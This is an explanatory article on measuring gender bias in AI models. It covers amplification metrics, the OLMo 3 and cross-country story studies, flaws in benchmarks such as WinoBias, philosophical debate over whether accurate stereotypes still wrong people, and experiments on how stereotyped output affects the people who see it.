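Women were the cooks in 66 percent of the training pictures of cooking and in 84 percent of the program's labels for new pictures, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. The overall figure is the sum of these differences for every pair of *o* and *g* whose bias score in the training data is above one half, divided by the number of activities or objects. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 0.05.

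In the invented example above, men are 88 percent of the workers in the training text and 70 percent in the stories. The amplification is 0.70 − 0.88 = −0.18, so the model reduced the skew. For the managers in Rudinger and colleagues' study, the amplification is 1 − 0.948, or about 0.05.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this formula can get the direction of a change wrong. In one of the picture collections that Zhao and colleagues used, men appear in about 71 percent of all the pictures but only 56 percent of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The formula classes ovens as a male object because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. The trained program labelled the person as a man in even fewer of the oven pictures, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula gave −0.10, indicating a reduction.

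The formula also mixes two kinds of error. A program may see a man and wrongly report a keyboard, or see a keyboard and wrongly report a man. Wang and Russakovsky calculate the two separately. For men and keyboards, the figures are

gender to object: P(program reports keyboard | man) − P(keyboard | man) = 0.0020 − 0.0032 = −0.0012

object to gender: P(program reports man | keyboard) − P(man | keyboard) = 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08

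where the vertical bar means "given that the picture really shows". The program reported too few keyboards in pictures of men and too many men in pictures of keyboards. Anyone who wanted to correct it would need to work on the part that recognises gender and could leave the part that recognises objects alone.

Much of the original amplification arose simply because the program labelled too many people as men (75.6 percent, when only 71.2 percent were). Wang and Russakovsky raised the confidence threshold for labelling someone a man until the overall share was right, and the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. It makes sense to check for this kind of overall skew before looking for stereotypes about particular objects.

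Measures of amplification treat the training data as the correct baseline, and no better formula can remove this limit. A program that labelled every picture correctly would show no amplification, however skewed the pictures were. The measures also work poorly on balanced data. According to *DPA* (2024), when the training data were evenly split, no earlier measure could show both the direction of the influence and whether the bias had grown or shrunk.

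Stories raise only one of the two questions, since the prompt supplies the occupation and the model supplies the gender. A character in a story has no true gender for the model to get wrong, so one can compare only the overall shares of each gender. That comparison is fair only if the training text and the prompts are about the same kind of worker.

### Stories from four stages of training

The study of OLMo 3 by Gadhia and colleagues is the most detailed test of free stories at each stage of training. A typical prompt asks the model to think of a nurse who has not attended university and write a story of up to 300 words about that person's life and work. The 15 occupations and two levels of education give 30 profiles. The base model and the versions after each of the three stages of post-training each wrote 20 stories per profile at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 9,600.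 In a second set of 9,600, the prompt also stated the person's gender.

The classifier that identified each character's gender was right for 90.5 percent of the stories with a stated gender, found no gender in 4 percent and gave the wrong one in 5.5 percent. Counting pronouns would have been simpler but would have missed the 15.9 percent of those stories that were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

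The odds of a female character rose to 2.31 times those of the base model (95 percent confidence interval 1.72 to 3.11), then to 2.77 times (1.65 to 4.65) and 3.14 times (2.14 to 4.62). All three intervals exclude 1, so the rise over the base model is unlikely to be chance. The increase from one stage to the next is far less certain because the intervals overlap heavily.

The first jump, to 2.31, is also hard to interpret because some of it may come from a change of prompt. The base model's prompt ended with the opening words of a story, while the other versions received an instruction. Those other versions all received the same wording, and the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.4 across them.

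The odds of a female character were twice as high when the prompt gave the worker a university education, and they fell when the randomness setting went up. Occupation had by far the largest effect. The odds were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.016 times as high for a mechanic as for an artist.

The ranking plausibly persists across the four versions, because the gaps between occupations are so large that a complete reshuffle would be hard to miss. However, Gadhia and colleagues report no test of the ranking. Their statistical model gives each occupation a single odds ratio for all four versions, so it assumes a stable ranking and cannot demonstrate one.

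OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce, and the excess grew with each training stage. The base model already wrote too many women in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. In many jobs, the excess is even larger when measured against the sample responses used in post-training, which lean male.

A model can write about more women and still make them more alike, which counting characters would not detect. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, so in the final version the stories about men were more varied by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

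How favourably the stories portrayed people depended more on occupation than on gender. The base model's stories portrayed women more favourably than men by 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between teachers and mechanics, over all versions, was 2.15 standard deviations.

### Other countries and other languages

OLMo 3 wrote its stories in English, and Gadhia and colleagues compared them with American statistics. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* tests eight other models, including GPT-5.1 and three adapted to local languages, and uses local people's views as the baseline. The researchers asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The answers differed by country. For instance, the Americans said secretaries are usually women, but the Indians said they are usually men.

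The models answered the same question and wrote scripts for videos, films and podcasts about "an Indian person" or "a Kenyan person" in each role. The prompts for scripts never mentioned gender. When the five general-purpose models were asked directly, their answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. In the scripts, the characters were more often men, especially in local languages.

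| Language and country | Men, by direct answer | Men, in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili, Kenya | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| English, United States | 41.1% | 51.3% |

The shift in Hausa is small enough to be chance, so not every local language clearly produces more men. The shift was also not significant when the prompts were in English but named India, Kenya or Nigeria. An English-only test would have missed the problem in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

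The two columns are not perfectly comparable. The direct answers were on a five-point scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women, and the researchers had to choose a percentage for each point. In the scripts, each character was a man, a woman or neither. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to three points as well, about three quarters of the shift remained, so its direction is solid but the exact percentages are uncertain.

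The study suggests that the models copy their source material. The models were writing scripts, and about 75 percent of characters in film and television are men. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose makers trained it further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, fits this explanation particularly well. It was the only model that leaned towards women in its scripts, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

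These results seem to contradict those for OLMo 3, which wrote too many women, but the models, languages, roles and prompts were different. OLMo 3's prompt included an instruction to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Mentioning gender may lead an assistant to avoid the male default, while asking for a film script may make that default more likely. If so, neither set of results shows how language models in general portray workers, and a developer has to test with the prompts and languages that the product's users will use.

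The researchers leave the choice of baseline to the deployers, policymakers and communities concerned. A model that matched local opinion would reproduce patterns that people in the country may be trying to change, while a model that always produced an equal split would impose its developer's values on them. The finding is useful whichever baseline they choose, because the Hindi scripts moved away from both local opinion and an equal split.

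### Faulty items and scores that do not carry over

Any of these tests can produce a precise number from badly chosen items. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists such pitfalls, and the tests in this section have several of them. In WinoBias, for example, the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation is that of the majority gender in its workforce. Its statistics put accountants at 61 percent women and salespeople at 48 percent, so "she" counts as stereotypical for an accountant and "he" for a salesperson, whether or not anybody believes that accounting is women's work. A gap in accuracy on WinoBias is therefore evidence that a system follows the gender makeup of the workforce, which is not always the same as following a stereotype.

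Winogender has a different flaw. *WinoPron* (2024) points out that the original analysis treated "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable and compared only masculine and feminine pronouns. Systems make more errors on some grammatical forms than on others, and more on rarer pronouns. A wrong answer may therefore come from difficulty with the pronoun itself rather than from an association between a gender and a job. Translation adds further errors. In the cross-country study, the researchers acknowledge that the Yoruba prompt for "cook" confused cooks with police officers.

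Published test questions also end up in training data. Kotek and colleagues cite a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-4 answered 26 percent of WinoBias questions wrongly when the answer went against the stereotype, and 8 percent when it fitted. The whole question set was freely available online, so it was probably in GPT-4's training data. A model may answer memorized sentences correctly and still follow the stereotype in new ones, so a low bias score on an old public test is weak evidence that the bias is gone.

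Even a flawless test may not predict how a system behaves in use. The best-known evidence is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, a study of word vectors by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. In one comparison, described in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), they trained coreference systems on different word vectors, then measured how much more accurate each system was on the stereotyped sentences in WinoBias than on the others. One possible objection is that the vector tests and the coreference comparison may have measured different things. A vector test about careers and families need not predict mistakes about physicians and secretaries, even if each measure is sound.

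Later studies of chat models have had mixed results. According to the cross-country study, Lum and colleagues (2025) compared artificial "trick tests" with realistic tasks in English and found no correlation between the results. Bai and colleagues did find a link. They had GPT-4 sort words and then make a related decision, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. When the sorting score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high, and the sorting score predicted the decisions better than a score based on vectors did. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so having just written "Julia" after "wedding" may itself have led it to give her the wedding workshop. That would make the link look stronger than it is.

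*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers in psychology have long had a similar disagreement about what the original association test measures in people. The paper also finds that letting a model reason before it answers reduces the measured bias for some associations but not others, so a score may hold for only one way of running the model.

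The measured bias also depends on the form of the decision. Bai and colleagues found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people. It nearly always approved of a female student studying science when asked about her alone. A developer whose product rates people individually would learn little from a test that makes the model choose between two people, such as Julia and Ben.

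## Whether an accurate association can still do wrong

If a model's gender association for an occupation matches the share of men and women who work in it, many people would conclude that the model has learned a fact and needs no correction. Others argue that even a true generalisation can wrong the people a system applies it to.

### The accuracy defence

The case for leaving accurate associations alone starts from the fact that a base rate, the frequency of something in a group, is evidence about the group's members. If 870 of 1,000 nurses are women, the odds that an unknown nurse is a woman are 870 to 130, or about 6.7 to 1. Suppose a text also mentions that the nurse has a hobby three times as common among men as among women. The odds fall to 2.2 to 1, which is still a 69 percent probability that the nurse is a woman. Someone who ignored the base rate and considered only the hobby would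 estimate 25 percent. Strong evidence can override the base rate, however. If the hobby were a hundred times as common among men, the probability would drop to 6 percent.

Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that most stereotypes are reasonably good evidence of this kind. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he counts over 50 studies that compare beliefs about groups with data such as census figures. When researchers average many people's beliefs, the correlation with the data nearly always exceeds 0.50. For single individuals, about half of the correlations exceed 0.50. Fewer than 5 percent of all effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim also holds that people use stereotypes fairly rationally, relying on them when they know little about a stranger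 and largely dropping them when they have clear information.

The evidence on gender is more mixed. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of studies published between 1975 and 2021. In 85 percent of 673 comparisons, people correctly judged whether men or women were higher on a trait. They were worse at judging the size of the difference, underestimating it for occupations and overestimating it for personality and social attitudes.

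*True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared people's beliefs about the gender ratios of occupations and other social roles with British statistics. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.849 for the 205 roles with reliable data, but people's estimates were less extreme than the actual ratios. According to the paper's fitted formula, people would estimate that women hold about 66 percent of the positions in a job that is 87 percent female. A program that writes "she" for every nurse depicts a share of 100 percent, so evidence that people's beliefs are accurate does not help to defend it.

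### The reply to Jussim

Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are stereotypes accurate?*, object that Jussim's studies measure the wrong kind of belief. Participants in those studies give numbers, such as the percentage of a group that finishes college. Bian and Cimpian argue that many stereotypes are generics, statements about a group that give no number, such as "women are caring". People accept or reject generics with little regard to how common the trait is in the group. They point out that most people agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do, and deny that books are paperbacks, although most books are.

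They also cite an experiment that asked people what they expected of an unfamiliar member of a category. Agreement with a generic statement about the category predicted those expectations better than people's own numerical estimates did, with an effect 53 percent larger. Someone could therefore know the right percentage and still judge people by the cruder generic belief.

In the SPSP essay, Jussim answers that nobody has measured what share of stereotypes are generics. He adds that agreeing with a generic doesn't necessarily mean believing an exaggeration. He would agree that Alaska is cold, though he knows that Juneau often reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Both points are fair. Jussim has good evidence that people's numerical beliefs about gender and work are roughly right, but less evidence that those beliefs guide how people treat one another. None of these studies can show that a particular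 AI system's association is accurate.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists have their own version of the accuracy defence. They speak of statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a visible characteristic, such as gender, to estimate something hidden, such as skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the theory to papers by Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973). In Phelps's model, an employer sees a test score *θ*, which equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. The best estimate of the skill is

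*E*(skill | *θ*) = [*σ*² / (*σ*² + *σ*ε²)] *θ* + [*σ*ε² / (*σ*² + *σ*ε²)] *μ*,

where *μ* is the average skill in the applicant's group, *σ*² is the variance of skill in that group and *σ*ε² is the variance of the error. The noisier the test, the more weight goes to the group average.

Suppose, hypothetically, that men's skill averages 60 and women's 50, and that skill within each group and test error both have a variance of 100. If a man and a woman each score 70, an employer who takes gender into account would estimate their skill at 65 and 60. With a better test, whose error variance is 25, the estimates would be 68 and 66. The employer need not dislike women, and ignoring gender would make the estimates less accurate. Yet two people with the same score get different offers, and the gap depends partly on how much the employer spends on testing.

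Women can also be disadvantaged when the averages are equal. If both groups average 60 but the test has an error variance of 300 for women, a woman who scores 70 gets an estimate of 62.5, while a man with the same score gets 65. A woman who scores 50 benefits, because her estimate is 57.5 and a man's is 55. A hiring system that assesses women's CVs less reliably could therefore underrate the best women even if it has learned nothing false about women in general.

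Discrimination described as "statistical" may still rest on incorrect beliefs. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 7 percent of empirical economics papers on discrimination consider that decision-makers' beliefs may be wrong. They show that overlooking this possibility can lead researchers to misidentify the cause of the discrimination.

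### A thousand nurses

Even with a correct base rate, the errors may fall on one group. Take 1,000 real nurses, 870 of them women, and a translator that knows only their occupation. These are the results to expect from four rules:

| Rule | Correct | Women misdescribed | Men misdescribed | A man's chance of being misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "she" | 870 | 0 | 130 | 100% |
| Write "she" at random 87% of the time | 774 | 113 | 113 | 87% |
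| Toss a coin | 500 | 435 | 65 | 50% |
| Leave the gender open | no guess | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Guessing each gender in proportion to its share only slightly reduces the errors about men. Flipping a coin halves those errors but causes 435 errors about women. Leaving the gender unspecified gives the reader less information and can be awkward in a language whose grammar marks gender.

If 13 percent of the invented nurses in stories were men, the stories would give an accurate picture of nursing and misdescribe no one. Matching the real proportion may therefore suit a fiction writer, even though it serves a translator badly.

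The table does not show whether the 130 men have a moral complaint or were merely unlucky. Philosophers have offered several arguments that they, or people in similar cases, have a moral complaint.

### Treating people as individuals

The most familiar argument runs as follows:

1. We owe it to people to treat them as individuals.
2. To judge someone only by a group statistic is to fail to treat that person as an individual.
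3. So judging someone only by a group statistic wrongs that person, even if the statistic is correct.

This argument applies even when the guess is right. Beeghly (2018) notes in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that a woman could object to someone assuming she is empathetic because she is a woman, even if she and most women are. If the argument is sound, the 870 women in the example have a complaint, as do the 130 men.

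But the second premise is too broad. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and asks a stranger in an official-looking uniform for help. The child judges the stranger entirely by the group the stranger appears to belong to, yet she hardly seems to do anything wrong. The argument needs a narrower account of what it means to treat someone as an individual.

In 2011, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that you treat people as individuals if you take into account all the relevant information reasonably available to you, including statistics. Munch and Knudsen quote and criticise this account in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Under it, a translator could write "she" and still treat a nurse as an individual if it had only the word "nurse" to go on, but not if it ignored a mention of the nurse's beard in the previous sentence. The account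 gives developers a useful test, but Benjamin Eidelson objects that it turns a complaint about a particular wrong into a general duty to be careful with evidence.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases this duty on autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. On his account, people may still generalise, but they do wrong when they fail to respect that capacity, for example by treating group membership as if it settled what a person will choose. *Differences that make a difference* describes an employer who passes over an ambitious young woman because women more often leave jobs to raise children. This case fits Eidelson's account because the employer is predicting a choice that is hers to make. A translator that uses "she" for a nurse of unknown gender predicts no choice, so his argument has much less force against the translator than against the hiring system.

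Munch and Knudsen reply that disrespecting someone's autonomy is different from disrespecting their individuality. Someone who wrongfully locks you up violates your autonomy but may still recognize you as an individual. Munch and Knudsen would base the duty on agency instead, so judgments about what a person will do should draw on that person's own beliefs, desires and intentions. On both accounts, the hiring system should find out what the applicant plans to do or leave the matter out of the decision.

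### Moral stakes and the evidence for a belief

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman there mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Tamar Szabó Gendler discusses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). If most of the Black men in the building worked there, the odds may have favoured her guess, but it still seems plain that the woman wronged him.

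Philosophers who defend moral encroachment argue that the evidence a person needs before taking something as settled depends on how bad a mistake would be, including the moral wrong of mistaking someone for a subordinate. So an accurate frequency may justify a guess about the weather but not the same degree of confidence about a stranger. In *Moral Encroachment* (2018), Sarah Moss defends the general idea that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it.

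Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) offers the version of the objection that best fits a translator. Bolinger objects to accepting a claim, that is, reasoning as if the alternatives were ruled out, when the evidence is too weak given the harm a mistake could do. She adds that such inferences repeatedly expose members of the same group to these mistakes. A translator that prints "she" without any sign of doubt does something similar, since it presents an 87 percent probability as a fact, and everyone it misgenders is a man.

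Whether to write "she" for a nurse whose gender is unknown depends on the stakes. Let *m* be the harm of misdescribing the nurse and *c* the harm of leaving the gender open. If "she" has a 13% chance of being wrong, writing it is worthwhile only if 0.13*m* is less than *c*, which means misdescribing someone must be less than about 7.7 times as bad as not stating a gender. That may be true in a weather report about a nurse's commute, but it probably isn't in a reference letter, where writing "they" does almost no harm.

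The calculation also suggests the best reply to moral encroachment, which is that one can keep the accurate belief and act cautiously without supposing that morality alters the evidence. The stakes changed what the translator should print, but the probability stayed at 87 percent. Gendler gives a reason to keep the accurate belief, which is that refusing to register base rates has its own drawback. A hospital manager who avoided noticing that few nurses are men could not ask why men stay away. But Gendler also argues that people who do register such facts have to spend effort controlling the associations that result, so in an unequal society either choice has a drawback.

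Unlike Gendler's human subjects, a developer can keep the model's probabilities and apply a separate rule to its output, such as showing both pronouns whenever the source text leaves the gender open. This works only where the rule can detect the problem, and it would not catch a story in which the nurse is merely gentler than the doctor.

### Generalisations that suggest a fixed nature

A true sentence about a group can also mislead through what it suggests. Sally Haslanger argues this in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011), and Sarah-Jane Leslie makes a related argument about prejudice in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017). People tend to hear "women are caring" as a claim about women's nature. If women do more caring because of the jobs and duties society gives them, the sentence conveys something false, even to a listener who could confirm the difference. Someone may then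 rightly refuse to assert it without denying any statistic.

Bian and Cimpian summarise experiments that support the premise about listeners. People who hear an unfamiliar generic usually assume that more than 90 percent of the group has the trait, and they take generics to describe deep, inherent properties. The premise about causes also has some support. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a cross-country study, coauthored by Eagly, which found that the belief that women are the more caring sex was stronger where women were more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. Eagly concludes that "gender stereotypes are not fiction", and that they reflect what people see around them. Her finding supports the accuracy defence but also counts against the idea that the stereotype simply records women's nature.

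Jussim's Alaska example is the obvious reply, since a listener may take a generic statement as only a loose summary. The argument also depends on wording. "About 87 percent of American nurses are women, partly because other professions long excluded them" contains the same association without suggesting a fixed nature. A story about one female nurse makes no general claim, but experiments would have to test whether thousands of such stories lead people to the generic belief anyway.

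### Compounding past injustice

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that accurate data can carry an old wrong into a new decision. One of her examples is an insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more for life insurance because they are more likely to die. The prediction may be correct, but the insurer makes the victims pay for what someone else did to them. Applied to pay, the argument looks like this:

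1. Some women earn less than they should because past employers treated them unjustly.
2. A system that recommends a salary on the basis of past earnings uses the results of that injustice as a reason to pay them less.
3. There is a moral reason not to make an injustice worse in this way.
4. So there is a moral reason not to use the figures like this, even if they are accurate.

Hellman treats the duty as only one reason to weigh against others. Critics can accept it and still hold that a firm that did not cause the injustice should not bear the whole burden of repairing it. They can also question the first premise, because a difference in earnings or occupation may have several causes, only some of them unjust. If a gap comes partly from free choices, the argument applies to only part of it.

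This objection is strong against a system that ranks women lower for engineering jobs because few women have been engineers, but it is weak against the translator's "she" for nurses, unless men are scarce in nursing because of an injustice to them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

In Arrow's model, a belief about a group can precede the facts it describes, contrary to what the accuracy defence assumes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a skilled worker produces goods worth 100, that checking an applicant's skill costs an employer 10, and that unskilled work pays 30. If competition leaves employers with no profit, they can pay a skilled worker 100 − 10/*π*, where *π* is the share of that worker's group who have trained. Skilled members of a group with few trained workers earn less because employers must recover the cost of checking the applicants who turn out to be unskilled.

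When 80 percent of a group has trained, a skilled worker earns 87.5, and training raises pay by 57.5. When 20 percent has trained, a skilled worker earns 50, and training raises pay by 20. Suppose men and women have the same talents and the same training costs, with 80 percent of each group able to train for less than 57.5 and 20 percent for less than 20. If employers expect 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women to be skilled, they will be right about both groups. They would also be right if they expected 80 percent of each group to be skilled.

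An accurate prediction can therefore still do harm. If employers' expectations help to cause a difference, we cannot conclude from their accuracy that the difference would exist without them. Similarly, Gygax and colleagues suggest that a shared belief that women are worse at mathematics may discourage girls from mathematical careers, although studies find little or no gender difference in children's performance. The same belief may also shape people's estimates of how many mathematicians are women, so the estimates and the real numbers may agree because they share a cause.

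Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015) concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but on average weak and short-lived. That is a good reason to doubt that one teacher's or manager's expectations have much effect. It is less reason to doubt the effect of a hiring system that many employers use, because an applicant whom the system underrates will be underrated at all of them. Arrow's model requires only that expectations affect what people gain by training, and widely used software could have that effect even if no one involved is prejudiced.

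### Holding an association and acting on it

These arguments concern people and may not carry over to machines. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Gabbrielle Johnson argues that machine bias and human implicit bias can be the same kind of thing. People and programs both have to go beyond their evidence, and they do so by relying on patterns in earlier cases. She describes a simple program that classifies each new case like the most similar cases it has stored. No line of the program expresses a stereotype, but its classifications can match those of someone who believes one. She suggests that a person's implicit bias may work in the same way, without the mind explicitly representing a stereotype. This also explains why deleting the gender label often fails to remove the bias in either case, since other features act as proxies for gender.

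The two function alike, but this likeness leaves open who is to blame. A person can notice a bias, disown it and try to counteract it. Eidelson (2015) holds that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. If a model has no attitudes, it cannot show disrespect in this sense, and the charge would have to apply to those who built or used it knowing what it did. Hellman's argument does not depend on disrespect, because a salary recommendation can compound an injustice regardless of the attitude behind it, if any.

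Most of the objections apply only once a system acts. A model whose internal numbers link "nurse" with "she" has not yet treated anyone as a mere member of a group, cut anyone's pay or discouraged anyone from training. The generics argument can apply once the model puts that association into words, depending on the wording. A model that uses the same association to correctly answer a question about the share of women in nursing gives nobody grounds for complaint.

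Basu's argument may be an exception, because it condemns some beliefs whether or not anyone acts on them. But those beliefs are about particular people, while an association between nursing and women is about nurses in general. The harder case is a chat model that infers that a user is a woman because the user mentioned a hospital shift, but never says so. If that inference counts as a belief, Basu's argument might cover it. The other objections can also apply to this unstated inference once it changes the advice the user gets.

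## What happens to people who see stereotyped output

Some objections to accurate associations depend on how output affects the people who see it. Bias researchers have often assumed such effects without testing for them.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems. It says such papers should state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Twenty-three of the papers gave only vague reasons for their work, or none. Thirty cited allocative harm, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to warn of harm in later uses, such as CV screening, without measuring any.

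Blodgett and colleagues count representational harm as harm in its own right, even if no one loses a job because of it, because language is one of the ways people pass on beliefs about groups and keep some groups below others. But that reason is itself a claim about effects on people, so it needs evidence too.

### Which associations people recognise as stereotypes

Two of the reviewers, Solon Barocas and Su Lin Blodgett, later worked on the most direct test of such effects. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied software that finds objects in photographs, like the search function of a phone's photo album. Such software sometimes reports an object that isn't there, such as an oven in a picture of a woman.

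At the start of one study, 80 people said whether Americans stereotypically link everyday objects with women, men or neither. Only 13 of 80 objects carried a stereotype according to more than half of those asked. These included handbags and hair dryers, linked with women, and ties and trucks, linked with men. Nobody named a stereotype for 18 of the objects, including the keyboard, although researchers had earlier cited a program's tendency to detect keyboards near men as an example of stereotyping. When a new group of 120 people judged a larger collection of 600 objects, 249 passed the same threshold.

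A measured skew may not match any stereotype that people recognise. Exactly which objects qualified is less certain, because only 11 to 30 people judged each of the 80 objects. For example, the oven qualified with 12 votes out of 23.

People who agreed that something was a stereotype often gave different reasons. To explain the link between women and cats, some mentioned the phrase "cat lady", while others said that women prefer cats to dogs or that cats are feminine animals. The most common reason for calling a stereotype harmful, at 40 percent of the reasons given, was that it discourages people from doing something. One participant thought the link between women and dining tables made people look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26 percent of the reasons were that a stereotype pressures people to do something, such as women having to prepare dinner.

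### Changed beliefs and felt harm

Wang and colleagues distinguish two effects that earlier work often treated as one. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is the distress that people report. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, a search result can change people's opinions of women even if nobody is upset by it.

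In an experiment looking for changes in belief and behaviour, 600 people saw a page of eight search results and were asked to imagine that it came from their own photo album. Three of the eight pictures were errors. Some participants saw results for "oven" that wrongly included pictures of women, and others saw results that wrongly included pictures of men. A control group saw the women again, but under the search word "bowl", which nobody had linked with women. Every picture with an oven also contained a bowl, so both searches could use the same photographs. A second version used hair dryers and toothbrushes.

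Participants then tagged and captioned pictures, as paid workers do to prepare training data. They also answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that the stereotyped errors had no significant effect on participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

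This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. With about 200 people in each group, a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Smaller differences are more likely to be missed, especially after the correction. The page also marked each error "Not in image", so participants knew the software was wrong and had little reason to learn anything about women from it. Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects are too diffuse and slow for a short experiment to detect, and recommend long-term observation.

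Stereotyped errors did feel more harmful to women. Another 100 people, half of them women, rated how personally harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotyped errors 1.06 points higher than neutral ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). For men the difference was 0.18 points and not significant (−0.23 to 0.59). Participants could see what the question was about, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, an average difference of one point among women is hard to dismiss when the errors only involved everyday objects such as ovens and hair dryers.

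### Lipstick on a man

The last of these studies used 60 objects from the larger collection and asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed each error made them feel. For example, an error fits the stereotype if the software reports lipstick on a woman who isn't wearing any, and violates it if the software reports it on a man. The table gives differences in points on the same ten-point scale. The last row is not in the paper but comes from adding its coefficients.

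| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that fit a stereotype, minus neutral errors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Errors that fit, minus errors that violate: all objects | 0.25 | −0.34 |
| Errors that fit, minus errors that violate: objects people don't wear | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Errors that fit, minus errors that violate: objects people wear | −0.20 | −0.97 |

Men found errors that violated gender stereotypes more upsetting than errors that fit them, and nearly all of that difference came from items people wear, such as clothing and cosmetics. Women's ratings of errors involving these items showed a slight difference in the same direction. Wang and colleagues separated worn items from other objects only after seeing the overall result, so the finding needs to be replicated.

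They conclude that developers cannot decide what to correct from felt harm alone. They suggest that the men's reaction may come from a sense that manhood needs constant proof, or from hostility to transgender people. If so, they argue, developers should give these reports less weight.

Developers have good reason to discount some distress. If a user were upset because a photo program labelled a woman as a surgeon, fairness would give the developer no reason to remove the label, because the user's distress would depend on a wish to keep women out of that role.

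It is much less clear that the men in this experiment were like that user. Wang and colleagues did not measure the men's attitudes to masculinity or to transgender people, so the explanation is a guess. A man may dislike being labeled in a picture as wearing lipstick because he expects others to mock him, and the mockery would harm him whatever one thinks of the people mocking him. Anxiety about manhood also can't explain why women rated the same errors slightly worse.

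Discounting a complaint is defensible if the decision depends on the reason for the complaint rather than who makes it, and if women's complaints get the same scrutiny. This requires asking people why an error upset them, which Wang and colleagues did for their list of stereotypes but not for these ratings. Developers can often avoid the question by fixing the software so that it no longer detects lipstick where there is none, which removes both kinds of error.

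A lack of complaints can also mislead. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. Otterbacher, Clough and colleagues (2018) gathered this evidence by showing image results to crowdworkers from three countries.

### Experiments in which beliefs did change

In a 2015 experiment, Kay and colleagues found that search results change what people believe about occupations. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations, then two weeks later saw search results with an altered share of women and estimated again. *Representativeness and face-ism* puts the shift at about 7 percent, which means that people would estimate a share about 7 percentage points higher after seeing a page of only women than after seeing a page of only men.

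Real pages are seldom so extreme. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) found that women made up about 42 percent of the people in image results for a field where they held half the jobs. If the earlier figure of 0.07 applies, this 8-point shortfall would lower a viewer's estimate of women's share by about half a percentage point (0.07 × 8 = 0.56). Seeing many such pages might produce a larger change, or each effect might fade before the next page. The experiment covered only one page per occupation.

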